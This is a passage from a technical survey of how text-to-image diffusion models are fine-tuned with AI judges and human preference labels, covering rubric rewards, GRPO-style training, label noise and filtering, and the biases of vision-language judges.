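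$$\mathrm{ACA}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} M(q_i, x)$$

An image with three correct objects out of four scores 0.75. To get a binary label, the program compares this score with a threshold, so the image counts as a win if the threshold is 0.7 and as a loss if it is 0.8. Developers can set a lower threshold for harder prompts, which is difficult to arrange with human raters. The labels then go into the same kind of loss function as in Diffusion-KTO.

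Training raised the average score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 43.3% to 46.9%. Accuracy on objects with a specified texture rose from 36.2% to 45.7%, but accuracy on coloured objects fell from 34.8% to 31.0%. The test set has only about 90 prompts, and the same automated check produced both the training labels and the test results, so the overall gain is weak evidence of improvement.

### Rubrics for more varied prompts

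Templates make it easy to turn a prompt into questions. For freely worded prompts, a language model can write the criteria, as in *Lens* (2026), a Microsoft technical report on a 3.8-billion-parameter text-to-image model. GPT-4.1 wrote 8,406 prompts covering ten categories, from animals to graphic design, and then ten criteria for each prompt. The team added one criterion to every list, requiring the whole image to be coherent and physically plausible.

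During training, GPT-4.1 mini receives each new image with the rubric for its prompt and returns a reward. For example, one prompt describes a child on a playground holding a red ball, with five empty swings behind the child and a sign on the fence. The rubric for this prompt requires exactly five swings, the child in the left foreground and the correct wording on the sign.

Automatically written rubrics can accidentally give some requirements more weight than others. Three of the ten criteria for the playground prompt mention the ball's bright red colour, while only one covers the sign. If the reward simply counted the criteria met, a wrong colour could lower it three times as much as a misspelled sign.

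The choice of training prompts also matters, because a judge's feedback can only improve skills that the prompts require. The Lens team trained versions of the model with the same judge on different sets of prompts. GenEval scores rose from 0.916 with a quarter of the prompts to 0.930 with all of them. Leaving out prompts for images containing written text lowered the score on a text-rendering test from 0.869 to 0.832.

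### PromptEcho: a score without a verdict

Liu and colleagues use a VLM without asking it to judge anything. Their method, PromptEcho, gives a frozen VLM the generated image and the request "Describe this image in detail." The VLM doesn't write a description. A program instead calculates how probable the original prompt would be as the VLM's answer:

$$R(x, c) = \frac{1}{|c|} \sum_{t=1}^{|c|} \log p_M(c_t \mid c_{<t}, x, q)$$

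Here $c_t$ is a token (a word or part of a word) of the prompt, $c_{<t}$ is the text before it, $q$ is the request and $|c|$ is the number of tokens. If the picture shows what the prompt describes, the prompt is a likely description of it, so the reward is high.

Suppose the prompt is "three red apples" and the picture shows three. The VLM might give the words probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, for a reward of −0.44. If the picture shows only two apples, the probability of "three" might fall to 0.1, and the reward would be −0.97. A single mistake has much less effect in a long prompt; with 300 tokens, the same error would lower the reward by only about 0.005.

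Liu and colleagues' method doesn't require human annotation or training a reward model. They used Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with 32 billion parameters, to write detailed captions for about 100,000 images. These captions served as prompts, and the same model supplied the rewards. For comparison, the researchers also asked it directly for a score.

The table shows results for Z-Image, an open generator with six billion parameters. Gemini 3 Flash compared images from the fine-tuned and original models on 2,000 detailed captions. The original model's GenEval score was 0.75.

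| Reward used in training | Fine-tuned model wins | Original wins | Ties | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptEcho, 32-billion-parameter VLM | 61.5% | 34.7% | 3.8% | 0.82 |
| PromptEcho, 8-billion-parameter VLM | 57.6% | 39.3% | 3.2% | 0.77 |
| Score requested from the 32-billion-parameter VLM | 28.0% | 31.3% | 40.8% | 0.76 |

The direct scores failed because the VLM often scored every image for a prompt the same, which left nothing to learn from. PromptEcho's reward is continuous, so it can separate images that differ only slightly. It also uses no random sampling, so the same image always gets the same reward.

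The win rates probably overstate the general improvement because the test captions came from the same source as the training captions. GenEval is a more independent test because its short prompts look nothing like those captions, and it still showed a large gain. But all of these tests used automatic judges, so they don't show whether people would prefer the new images.

PromptEcho also measures quality narrowly, by how well an image fits its description, and a beautiful picture and a dull one can fit equally well. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not give a useful signal where the VLM lacks expertise, such as in photographic aesthetics or the detection of subtle spelling errors.

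### The generator as its own judge

A generator trained with Diffusion-DPO contains an implicit reward, so it can also rank images. He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL*, use this to stretch a small set of human labels. They start by training a generator with Diffusion-DPO on 50,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, about 6% of the untied pairs. Training then continues in rounds:

1. The current model makes eight images for each of 10,000 to 20,000 new prompts.
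2. A program computes each image's implicit reward by comparing the current model with a fixed earlier copy.
3. The images with the highest and lowest rewards become the winner and loser of a new pair.
4. The model trains on a mixture of these pairs and the original human ones, with the model from the previous round as the reference.

The test by Wallace and colleagues showed that the implicit reward of Stable Diffusion 1.5 does not score images very accurately. Pairing the best and worst of eight images probably helps, since the gap between them is usually wider than between two random images. In the first round, this method gave slightly higher scores than choosing pairs at random.

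The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic prompts.

| Training | Human pairs | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic predictor | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.62 | −0.013 | 5.38 | 26.21 |
| Human pairs only | 50,000 | 20.80 | 0.072 | 5.42 | 26.38 |
| SAIL, three rounds | 50,000 | 21.00 | 0.233 | 5.49 | 26.75 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 851,293 | 21.07 | 0.206 | 5.48 | 26.57 |

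With 6% of the human labels, SAIL scored slightly higher on three measures than Diffusion-DPO trained on the full dataset, and slightly lower on PickScore. These are small differences between automatic scores, so it is safer to conclude that the two methods performed about equally, which would still be a good result for SAIL with so few labels.

In the new pairs, the model applies the preferences it learned from the 50,000 human choices to new prompts and to images like those it currently makes, so the pairs add no new information about what people like. The human pairs remain necessary in later rounds. When He and colleagues left them out in the second round, PickScore fell from 20.95 to 20.86, below its level after the first round. Images made from different starting noise began to look alike, while the model's confidence in its own choices rose above 90%. On PartiPrompts, a fourth round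 lowered PickScore and ImageReward slightly even with the human pairs included.

### Why online reinforcement learning needs an automatic judge

In online reinforcement learning, the generator keeps making new images during training, and each update depends on their scores. Lens made 24 images for each of 48 prompts at every training step, which comes to 1,152 images per step and about 207,000 over 180 steps.

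If a person needed 30 seconds to check an image against its rubric, one step would take nearly ten hours and the whole run more than 1,700 hours. Developers could divide the work among many people, but training would still have to wait at each step. Developers also couldn't prepare the labels in advance, because each batch comes from a model that didn't exist until the previous update. People can supply feedback during training, as they did for D3PO and HERO, but only on a smaller scale or for a narrow task.

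### Flow-GRPO and the group average

*Flow-GRPO* (2025) adapts Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method for language models, to newer image generators. Many of these, including Stable Diffusion 3, use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity (the direction and speed of the path between noise and image). The usual sampler adds no randomness after the initial noise, so the same starting noise always gives the same picture.

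Reinforcement learning needs random steps so that it can try alternatives and raise or lower their probabilities. Flow-GRPO therefore adds noise at each step and adjusts the velocity to compensate. The adjustment preserves the overall distribution of images at every noise level (*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, 2026).

The training loop, which *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out in general form, starts by generating a group of $G$ images for one prompt. A judge gives each image a reward $R_i$. A program then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation to get the advantage:

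$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of the denoising steps that produced images with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those that produced images with negative advantages. The updated model then generates a new group of images. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that the group mean replaces a second network that some older methods train to predict the expected reward.

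The table gives worked examples for two groups of four images. Both groups have a mean reward of 0.60, but the rewards in the second group are ten times closer together.

| Image | Reward, wide group | Reward, close group | Advantage in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.63 | +1.60 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.59 | −0.53 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.58 | −1.07 |

The advantages are the same in both groups because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gaps between scores. A difference of 0.03 between two images may be only noise in the judge's scores, but it has the same effect as a difference of 0.30. PromptEcho subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so smaller gaps produce smaller advantages.

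Subtracting the group's mean reward also discards the rubric's absolute standard, so training favors the best image in a group even when all of its images are poor, as in Diffusion LAIR. If all four rewards are equal, every difference from the mean is zero and the judge's scores provide no training signal.

For each denoising step, training then compares the probability under the updated model with the probability under the model that made the images. With $\rho$ as this ratio, the update maximises

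$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

averaged over images and steps, minus the usual KL penalty. The clip function keeps $\rho$ within the given limits. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, for example, raising the probability of one of image A's steps by 20% increases the objective, but raising it further brings no extra benefit. This prevents a single group from changing the model too much.

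Every step that led to an image gets the same advantage, as in D3PO. If the layout is good but the details are poor, training can't reward the early steps and penalise the late ones. Liu and colleagues warn that the noise added by the random sampler can lower image quality during training, and they chose a method with ordinary sampling for PromptEcho.

### DiffusionNFT in two recent models

Both Lens and WeLM-Image, a model from Tencent's WeChat Vision team, use a different method called DiffusionNFT. It keeps the idea of comparing images within a group but needs no step probabilities. As the Lens report explains, the method first converts each reward into a number between 0 and 1:

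$$r = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\, \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{R - \mathrm{mean}}{Z}, -1, 1\right)$$

The mean is taken over images from the same prompt, while the divisor $Z$ is typically the standard deviation of all rewards, not only those in the group. Small gaps between rewards therefore have a small effect. With $Z = 0.2$, the images in the wide group get values of 1.00, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.00, while those in the close group get 0.575, 0.50, 0.475 and 0.45.

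Training then adds noise to the finished images and uses a version of the ordinary denoising loss. Let $v$ be the correct velocity, $v_\theta$ the new model's prediction and $v_{\mathrm{old}}$ the prediction of the model before the update. With the setting used for Lens, the loss is

$$r\,\lVert v_\theta - v \rVert^2 + (1-r)\,\lVert (2v_{\mathrm{old}} - v_\theta) - v \rVert^2$$

The first term is the usual denoising loss. The second reflects the new prediction around the old one, so lowering this term pushes the new prediction in the opposite direction. At the start of an update, the net push is proportional to $2r - 1$. The model moves toward image A, which has $r = 1$, moves away from image D, which has $r = 0$, and does not change for image B. Reward-weighted training does not push the model away from bad images.

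### WeLM-Image: four rewards for one picture

*WeLM-Image* (2026) describes an image generator intended for WeChat, Tencent's messaging app. Its team trained four VLM rewards for prompt match, aesthetics, written text and natural appearance. During training, they normalise each reward separately within a group before combining them, so that a reward with a wide range of scores doesn't dominate the others.

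To score prompt alignment, a model writes a rubric before seeing any images. It chooses criteria from a prepared pool, such as object counts, spatial relations and style, and gives more weight to the most important ones. The judge then sees all the images for the prompt together and decides whether each one meets each criterion. According to the WeLM-Image team, judging the images side by side makes the scores more consistent and small differences easier to detect.

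Aesthetic quality is harder to break down into yes-or-no criteria, so the team used comparisons. They first trained a VLM to compare two images for the same prompt by composition, lighting, colour, texture and overall appeal. The training data included the winner of each comparison, visual evidence, and a score and importance weight for each quality.

Comparing every pair of images during reinforcement learning would be slow, because a group of 24 images, the size used for Lens, contains 276 pairs. The Lens team instead had a vision-language model compare each training image with several other images and combined the results into one score. They then trained a second model to predict that score from a single image. This model needs only 24 evaluations per group, and the scores it was trained on still come from comparisons.

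Other parts of the system target specific faults. One model detects malformed letters and Chinese characters, because the team found open VLMs were weak at this. The text reward also penalises any writing in the image when the prompt makes it inappropriate. A separate reward covers signs of artificial images, such as plastic-looking skin and repeated patterns.

Before training, the team generated images for each prompt and kept only prompts whose rewards had a moderate average and enough variation. This avoids using computation on prompts whose images all succeed or all fail. They also weighted the rewards by the type of prompt, so that text rendering matters more for a poster and deformities matter more for a portrait.

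The weighting of several rewards can itself cause errors, as the system for image editing makes clear. It scores an edited image from 0 to 1 for following the instruction ($r_P$), preserving the rest of the picture ($r_C$) and visual quality ($r_Q$), and combines the results as follows:

$$r_{\mathrm{edit}} = r_P\,(0.4 + 0.4\,r_C + 0.2\,r_Q)$$

If the model returns a good original photograph unchanged, $r_C$ and $r_Q$ could both be 1 while $r_P$ is 0. The formula gives this failed edit a reward of zero, whereas a simple average would give it 0.67.

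The WeLM-Image report ranks the model first among the open models compared on two text-to-image benchmarks. That ranking depends on the architecture and training data as well as the rewards, so it is weak evidence of how much each judge contributed.

### Where human labels still enter

AI judges differ widely in how much they depend on people's judgments of images.

| System | Human judgments of images used for the signal |
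|---|---|
| Syn-Pic (Karthik and colleagues) | Choices and rankings behind four of the five scoring models |
| SAIL (He and colleagues) | 50,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs, reused in every round |
| WeLM-Image (*WeLM-Image*) | A modest set of annotated images for detecting deformities; the report doesn't specify who made the aesthetic comparisons |
| CompAlign (*CompAlign*) | None collected for the method |
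| Lens (*Lens*) | None collected for the rubric rewards |
| PromptEcho (Liu and colleagues) | None collected for the method |

The methods that collected no human judgments still rely on commercial or open VLMs trained on human-made text and images. People also decide what the VLMs judge and how. The CompAlign researchers chose the threshold for a win, and the Lens team chose the prompt categories and wrote the requirement for physical plausibility. These choices affect every image in training, although people did not make them by comparing images.

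Human judgments seem easiest to replace when the prompt sets the standard for judging the image. A vision-language model (VLM) can check whether an image has the requested number of swings without knowing what people like. For aesthetics, the prompt rarely settles which picture is better, and the WeLM-Image team trained a separate comparison model instead of relying on a rubric. Deformities fall between these two cases. The team found that general VLMs often missed them but could explain a defect well when given its rough category. These explanations provided much of the training data for the team's deformity detector, so it needed relatively few annotated images.

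## Errors and disagreement in human labels

Most of the AI judges described so far are based on people's recorded choices, and people often disagree. Researchers tend to call a label "noisy" if most people would have chosen differently, but this can happen for four different reasons. Collecting more labels per image pair helps with only some of them.

| Source of disagreement | Example | What averaging over raters does |
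|---|---|---|
| Slip of attention | A rater misreads the task or clicks the wrong image | Removes it |
| Close call | The images are about equally good, and the same person might choose differently tomorrow | Shows, with enough votes, that the preference is near 50% |
| Difference of taste | Some people like vivid colours and others prefer muted ones | Hides it behind the majority's choice |
| Conflict between criteria | One image is prettier and the other matches the prompt better | Hides it behind an average trade-off |

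If five raters each make a mistake 10% of the time, independently, their majority vote is wrong less than 1% of the time. Majority voting helps much less when the choice is close. If each rater has a 55% chance of choosing image A, the majority chooses A only 59% of the time. In such cases, the share of votes for each image is more informative than the majority choice.

As an example of differing tastes, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, showed 25 people a Pick-a-Pic pair for the prompt "A human girl who used to be a cat, fantasy illustration". Eighteen preferred one image, and seven preferred the other, which was the one the dataset labelled as preferred. A majority vote would reverse the label, but it wouldn't show that the original user had made a mistake. The split alone also doesn't show whether people's tastes differed or the two images were hard to choose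 between. Asking the same people again would help, because people with a firm preference should repeat their answers.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, count attention lapses and unclear instructions as noise in text labels, but treat disagreement as useful information when raters have to draw on their own experience and beliefs. They also warn against pursuing agreement for its own sake. In one study of television violence, detailed rules produced high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Guidelines for judging images carry a similar risk. Telling annotators to put fidelity above prompt alignment makes their labels more consistent, but the labels then reflect the guideline author's preference between the two instead of the annotators' own.

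### How often people agree

Published agreement figures depend on who judged the images, how many people judged each one and how different the images were.

| Dataset | Raters | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Annotators judging the same pairs | Two annotators choose the same image | 65.3% |
| ImageReward | Researchers judging the same pairs | Two researchers choose the same image | 71.2% |
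| ImageReward | Researchers and annotators | A researcher agrees with the annotators' majority | 73.4% |
| HPD v2, test set | 10 per group of images | Agreement on pairs, averaged separately for each two image sources | 61.6% to 93.1% |
| HPD v2, training set | 1 per group of images | Agreement can't be measured | none |
| HPDv3, qualification set | 20 artists for 600 pairs | "Convergence rate" among the artists | 80% |
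| Pick-a-Pic | 1 per pair, the user who wrote the prompt | Other people predict the user's choice, with half credit for some ties | 68.0% |

HPD v2 is the dataset behind HPSv2. HPDv3's main dataset had 9 to 19 annotators per pair.

Two people guessing at random would agree on half of untied pairs, so 65.3% is fairly low. If every pair were equally difficult, that rate would mean about 78% of people preferred the more popular image in each pair. Kraus and Kroll recommend statistics such as Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With two equally common answers, 65.3% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.31. *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reports similar or higher values, from 0.33 to 0.58, for three annotators comparing sets of images on a graded scale. In some cases where no two annotators agreed, both sets were relevant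 to the prompt, which suggests the sets were hard to tell apart in quality.

*Human Preference Score v2* reports that annotators of its dataset, HPD v2, agree less when two generators are similar in quality. Agreement averages about 78% across all 45 pairs of image sources in the test set. But the training set contains only photographs and images from four of the nine generators. Across the ten pairs of those five sources, agreement averages only about 66%, almost the same as for ImageReward. The higher overall average comes largely from comparisons with weaker generators that the training set leaves out.

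*HPSv3* reports training only on pairs with an "inter-annotator confidence" above 95%, apart from some Midjourney images with labels collected on Discord. If confidence means the share of votes, this rule requires unanimity, because even 18 votes out of 19 is only 94.7%. Such a rule would remove nearly all accidental errors and close calls, along with any pair on which annotators' tastes differ.

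Ratings of single images also depend on how each person uses the scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators' average aesthetic scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. Some annotators gave the highest or lowest score 10% of the time, while others did so 81% of the time. The rankings implied by pairwise choices were closer to the group consensus. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), three people rated each image on a five-point scale. All three gave the same score in about 25% of cases, and their scores were within one point of each other in about 85%. A one-point difference can still change a binary label if it crosses the threshold for "good".

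### What random flips do to a preference

Suppose a fraction $p$ of people truly prefer image A to image B, but a random fraction $e$ of the labels are reversed. The observed preference is

$$p_{\mathrm{obs}} = p(1-e) + (1-p)e$$

If people prefer one image to another with probability $p$, and each label is flipped with probability $e$, the labels favor that image with probability $p(1-e) + (1-p)e$. With $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, this probability is $0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74$. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two images' scores is $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, so the flips reduce it from 2.20 to 1.05.

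| True preference | Observed at $e=0.2$ | True margin | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

If labels are flipped at random and fewer than half are wrong, the same image still wins on average, so a reward model can learn the right order with enough data. But the flips shrink large differences in reward the most, so an obvious failure looks only moderately worse than a good picture. When 20% of labels are flipped, the learned difference can't exceed 1.39, however strong the true preference is. For preferences near 50%, finding the better image also takes about 2.8 times as many labels as it would without flips.

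The same thing happens in Diffusion-DPO, where a pair's influence on the weights is one minus the probability the model gives its label. Once the model gives A a probability of 0.74, the 74% of labels that favour A each have an influence of 0.26, and the 26% that favour B each have an influence of 0.74. The two effects cancel, so training settles at 0.74 instead of the true 0.90.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of label errors by reversing some Pick-a-Pic labels at random before training Stable Diffusion 1.5. With the original labels, Diffusion-DPO raised the average ImageReward score from −0.15 to 0.16. With 20% of the labels reversed, the score rose only to 0.00, about half the improvement, and the reduction was similar on SDXL. With 30% reversed, the score was −0.05, still above the original model's. Real mistakes may have a different effect because they probably cluster on difficult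 pairs instead of being spread evenly.

One response is to build the possibility of error into the loss. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, describe a "conservative" DPO loss that assumes each label is wrong with probability $\omega$:

$$(1-\omega)\,\mathcal{L}(x_w, x_l) + \omega\,\mathcal{L}(x_l, x_w)$$

With $\omega = 0.2$, the loss for a single pair is lowest at a margin of 1.39. This limits how much any one label can change the model, but the limit applies equally to correct and incorrect labels.

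### Winners that score worse on some criterion

A user who chooses between two images gives a single answer, even if one is more attractive and the other matches the prompt better. To estimate how often this happens, *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) applies automatic scores to the 511,840 untied pairs in the first release of Pick-a-Pic. Nearly half of the winning images have a lower aesthetic score than the losing image in the same pair. About 40% have a lower CLIP score, and about 40% have a lower VQAScore. In more than 70% of pairs, the winner scores lower on aesthetics, CLIP or both.

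These figures probably overstate the conflict. The aesthetic predictor is no better than chance on Pick-a-Pic choices, so it would give many winners a lower score even if users never traded beauty against accuracy. If the winner had the higher aesthetic score in 50% of pairs and, independently, the higher CLIP score in 60%, it would score lower on at least one of them in 70% of pairs, close to the reported figure. Measuring how often users faced such a trade-off would require people to judge each criterion separately.

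### A correct label at the wrong denoising step

Diffusion-DPO and D3PO apply the label on a finished image to every noisy image along its denoising path. This can be wrong when the preferred image is better in some respects and worse in others. In *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization*, Liang, Yuan and colleagues give an example for the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog", where the preferred image has the better layout but the cat's leg merges into the dog's body. The label is right for the early steps that set the layout, but it also rewards the later steps that drew the faulty leg.

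If the winning image has finer detail but matches the prompt less well, heavy noise hides that detail, and the losing image may be the better one at a noisy step. Liang and colleagues say it is hard to measure how often such disagreements occur, because labelling even a test set would be difficult.

Step-by-step preference optimization (SPO) makes new comparisons during generation. At each step, it produces four slightly cleaner versions of one noisy image. A preference model that takes the current noise level as input picks the best and worst, and SPO trains the generator on that pair with a DPO loss. The next step starts from one of the four, chosen at random. The four versions share a layout, so the comparison is mostly about details.

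Ten people compared SPO with Diffusion-DPO on SDXL, using 300 prompts. They preferred SPO's images for visual appeal 58.3% of the time and Diffusion-DPO's 22.5% of the time, with the rest tied. But SPO scored 55.2% on GenEval and Diffusion-DPO scored 59.6%. Concentrating on small differences seems to improve the details, but the model loses some of what it could learn about layout and content from the original choices.

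SPO only partly solves the problem it was designed to address. To train its preference model, Liang and colleagues add the same noise to both images in a human-labelled pair and assume that the preference stays the same. They also exclude the noisiest quarter of the steps from fine-tuning. Including those steps lowered the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5's ImageReward score from 0.17 to −0.45, below the original model's −0.16.

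Latent Preference Optimization (LPO), the method in the 2025 latent reward model paper, uses a diffusion model to score noisy images directly. SPO's scoring model instead needs an estimate of the clean image, which is very blurred at high noise. Training with LPO on only the early, noisiest steps gave an ImageReward score of 0.63, almost as high as the 0.66 from training on all steps. The early steps can therefore provide a useful signal if the scoring model can evaluate them.

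### Keeping pairs whose criteria agree

LPO also filters the human labels used to train its judge. A winner that is better on every criterion is more likely to remain the better image after noise is added. The researchers tried three rules, which all require the winner to score at least as high as the loser on CLIP and VQAScore but differ in how far its aesthetic score may fall below the loser's. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 after fine-tuning with each judge.

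| Aesthetic rule for the winner | Pairs kept | Aesthetic predictor | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter on any criterion | 511,840 | 5.77 | 45.66 | 21.49 |
| At least as high as the loser | 101,573 | 6.39 | 45.77 | 21.61 |
| At most 0.5 lower | 168,539 | 5.95 | 48.39 | 21.69 |
| At most 1 lower | 201,885 | 5.75 | 48.62 | 21.47 |

The middle rule did best on PickScore, but most of LPO's improvement came without filtering, which raised the score from the original model's 20.56 to 21.49. The rule has more effect on what the generator learns to favour. Requiring the winner to be at least as good on all three scores made the judge's scoring give more weight to appearance and less to the prompt. Loosening the aesthetic limit reversed this. The filter therefore sets a new trade-off between appearance and accuracy to the prompt, which the researchers chose using automatic scores.

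### FiFA: selecting clear comparisons

Yang and colleagues select pairs with a method called FiFA. It gives each pair a score:

$$\big|r(c, x_w) - r(c, x_l)\big| + \alpha\, q(c) + \gamma \log d(c)$$

The first term is the difference between the two images' scores under a reward model, which is PickScore for the Pick-a-Pic data. A language model gives each prompt a quality rating, $q(c)$, which is zero for sexual or otherwise unsuitable prompts. The distance $d(c)$ is larger for prompts unlike the others, so the last term favours variety. The researchers kept the 5,000 highest-scoring pairs out of about 850,000.

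On 400 prompts with three annotators each, people preferred SDXL trained on the pairs selected by FiFA 54.8% of the time and SDXL trained on the full dataset 37.0% of the time. The two models' PickScores were nearly equal, at 22.76 and 22.73 on Pick-a-Pic prompts. The full-data model was a released checkpoint trained for ten times as many steps, so the selection may not explain the whole difference. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, choosing pairs at random did worse than FiFA, and choosing those with the smallest PickScore differences did worst. This supports the idea that models learn more from clear comparisons, though PickScore was used both to select the pairs and to measure the results.

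FiFA mainly removes pairs with a small difference between the images, and does little to remove mistaken clicks. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, a pair with an obvious winner gets the same score whether the user clicked the right image or the wrong one. FiFA may also remove pairs where the choice is a matter of taste. Yang and colleagues observe that images in low-difference pairs often differ only in style, so the preferred image may depend on the annotator.

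### Giving minority labels less weight

Adaptive-DPO, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, keeps all the pairs but reduces the influence of labels that appear to be in the minority. It compares the current generator with averaged versions of its earlier weights. Let $\ell$ be one version's log-ratio for a pair, which is positive when that version agrees with the label more than the reference model does. The method calculates

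$$u = s \cdot c, \qquad W = \frac{1}{1 + k_1 u}$$

Here $c$ is the average probability, after scaling, that the versions give to the opposite of the label, and $s$ is the variance of $\ell$ across them. The weight $W$ multiplies the pair's loss. With $k_1 = 10$, a pair with $c = 0.9$ and $s = 0.4$ has a weight of 0.22, while a pair with $c = 0.2$ and $s = 0.05$ has a weight of 0.91. The loss also uses a larger margin for pairs with a low $u$.

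The idea assumes that models usually learn common patterns before they fit exceptions. One weakness is that the formula multiplies $c$ by $s$. If every version firmly contradicts a label, $c$ is close to 1 but $s$ may be close to 0, and the pair then keeps most of its weight. The formula could therefore miss an obvious mistake while reducing the influence of a pair that is difficult for the model.

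The table gives average ImageReward scores on Pick-a-Pic validation prompts. Robust-DPO corrects for an assumed rate of label errors. The voting method takes a majority vote among the human label and four automatic scores, then trains on the result.

| Training | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.15 | 0.51 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| Robust-DPO | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Fine-tuning on winning images | 0.31 | 0.59 |
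| Voting, then Diffusion-DPO | 0.32 | not tested |
| Adaptive-DPO | 0.43 | 0.95 |

Adaptive-DPO reached 0.31 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 30% of the labels reversed, well above Diffusion-DPO's 0.16 with the original labels. Either the original data contain many harmful labels or Adaptive-DPO's loss helps for other reasons as well. Adaptive-DPO's advantage over Robust-DPO is much smaller on SDXL.

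### Legitimate taste among the discarded labels

Zhang and colleagues describe some minority choices as valid preferences, but their method aims to reduce the influence of all minority labels. In their example with 25 people, the method would give less weight to the choice of the user who wrote the prompt, even though seven of the 25 agreed with it. Kraus and Kroll would treat such a disagreement as information worth keeping.

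Automatic scores can't show whether moving a generator closer to the common taste harms users with other tastes. ImageReward and PickScore each learned one standard from many people's judgments, so the generator should score higher even if it serves those users worse. The same problem affects LPO's filter and FiFA, which use automatic scores to decide which human choices to keep.

Following the majority is reasonable when a generator knows nothing about its user, because the image that 18 of 25 people prefer will please more people. But a 72% preference justifies only a moderate margin between the two images' scores, about 0.94 in the Bradley–Terry model. If a filter removes the other 28% of labels from similar pairs, the majority's choice appears unanimous, and training keeps increasing the margin.

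*Personalize at Test Time* notes that Pick-a-Pic includes user identifiers. These make it possible to check what the filters remove. Labelling mistakes should look fairly random within each person's history. If the choices a filter removes instead come mainly from particular users and consistently favour the same styles, it is probably removing real differences in taste.

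## How AI judges err and how models exploit them

When one person clicks on the wrong image, the next person may well click on the right one, so the mistakes of a crowd partly cancel out. An AI judge tends to repeat its mistakes. Its score for an image has three parts:

$$s(c, x) = q(c, x) + b(c, x) + \text{noise}$$

Here $q$ is the quality people would see, $b$ is the judge's bias for or against some feature of the image, and the noise is whatever changes when the judge scores the same image again. Averaging many scores from one judge reduces the noise but does not change $b$.

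Suppose 60% of people prefer a natural-looking picture to a more saturated one, but an AI judge favors saturation enough to reverse that preference. The judge will pick the saturated picture nearly every time, so a thousand of its labels will look like near-unanimous agreement. Random label errors shrink the apparent difference between two images, but this bias reverses it, and training then moves the generator toward the saturated look that most people like less.

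*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) separates the two kinds of error in a study of image editing. One judge, Qwen3.5, reversed 10.5% of its verdicts when the researchers repeated the same question and 60.9% when they swapped the order of the two images.

Human raters share biases too. For example, those who compared SDXL models preferred vivid colours. A reward model trained on people's choices learns those biases and makes errors of its own.

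### Accuracy against human choices

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 1,000 pairs of images from recent generators. Nine AI models first judged each candidate pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded pairs on which at least 90% of the judgments agreed. Three professional annotators then compared the images in each remaining pair. The researchers dropped pairs on which the annotators strongly disagreed or had no clear preference, which left about half.

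*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports newer results on this benchmark and on the HPDv3 test set. The figures are the percentages of pairs on which the judge agreed with people.

| Judge | HPDv3 | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 54.0 |
| PickScore | 65.6 | 58.6 |
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 60.2 |
| UnifiedReward-Thinking | 68.1 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5 | 72.4 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6 | 75.1 |
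| Gemini 3.1 Pro with a generated rubric | 78.3 | 78.9 |

To make the rubric, a vision-language model takes a small set of image pairs and explains why one image in each pair was preferred. A second call checks that each explanation leads to the preferred image, and a language model merges the explanations into one checklist.

The best judge disagrees with people on about one pair in five. The human annotators agreed with one another 95.3% of the time, but comparing these figures exaggerates the gap between AI judges and people, because the filtering removed pairs that were easy for AI judges and pairs that were hard for people.

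Hu and colleagues found that AI judges agreed with people up to 12 percentage points less often when both images came from the same generator. In reinforcement learning, all the images in a group come from the same generator, so a judge's accuracy on a benchmark that mixes generators may overstate how useful it is for training.

### Order of presentation and counting

In the HPDv3 tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 91.7% of the time with the images in the dataset's original order and 61.5% when the researchers reversed them. Qwen3-VL-8B's agreement fell from 84.5% to 49.9%. Gaps this wide can arise only if the preferred image is usually in the same position in the original order, so testing in that order alone would have greatly overstated both judges' agreement with people.

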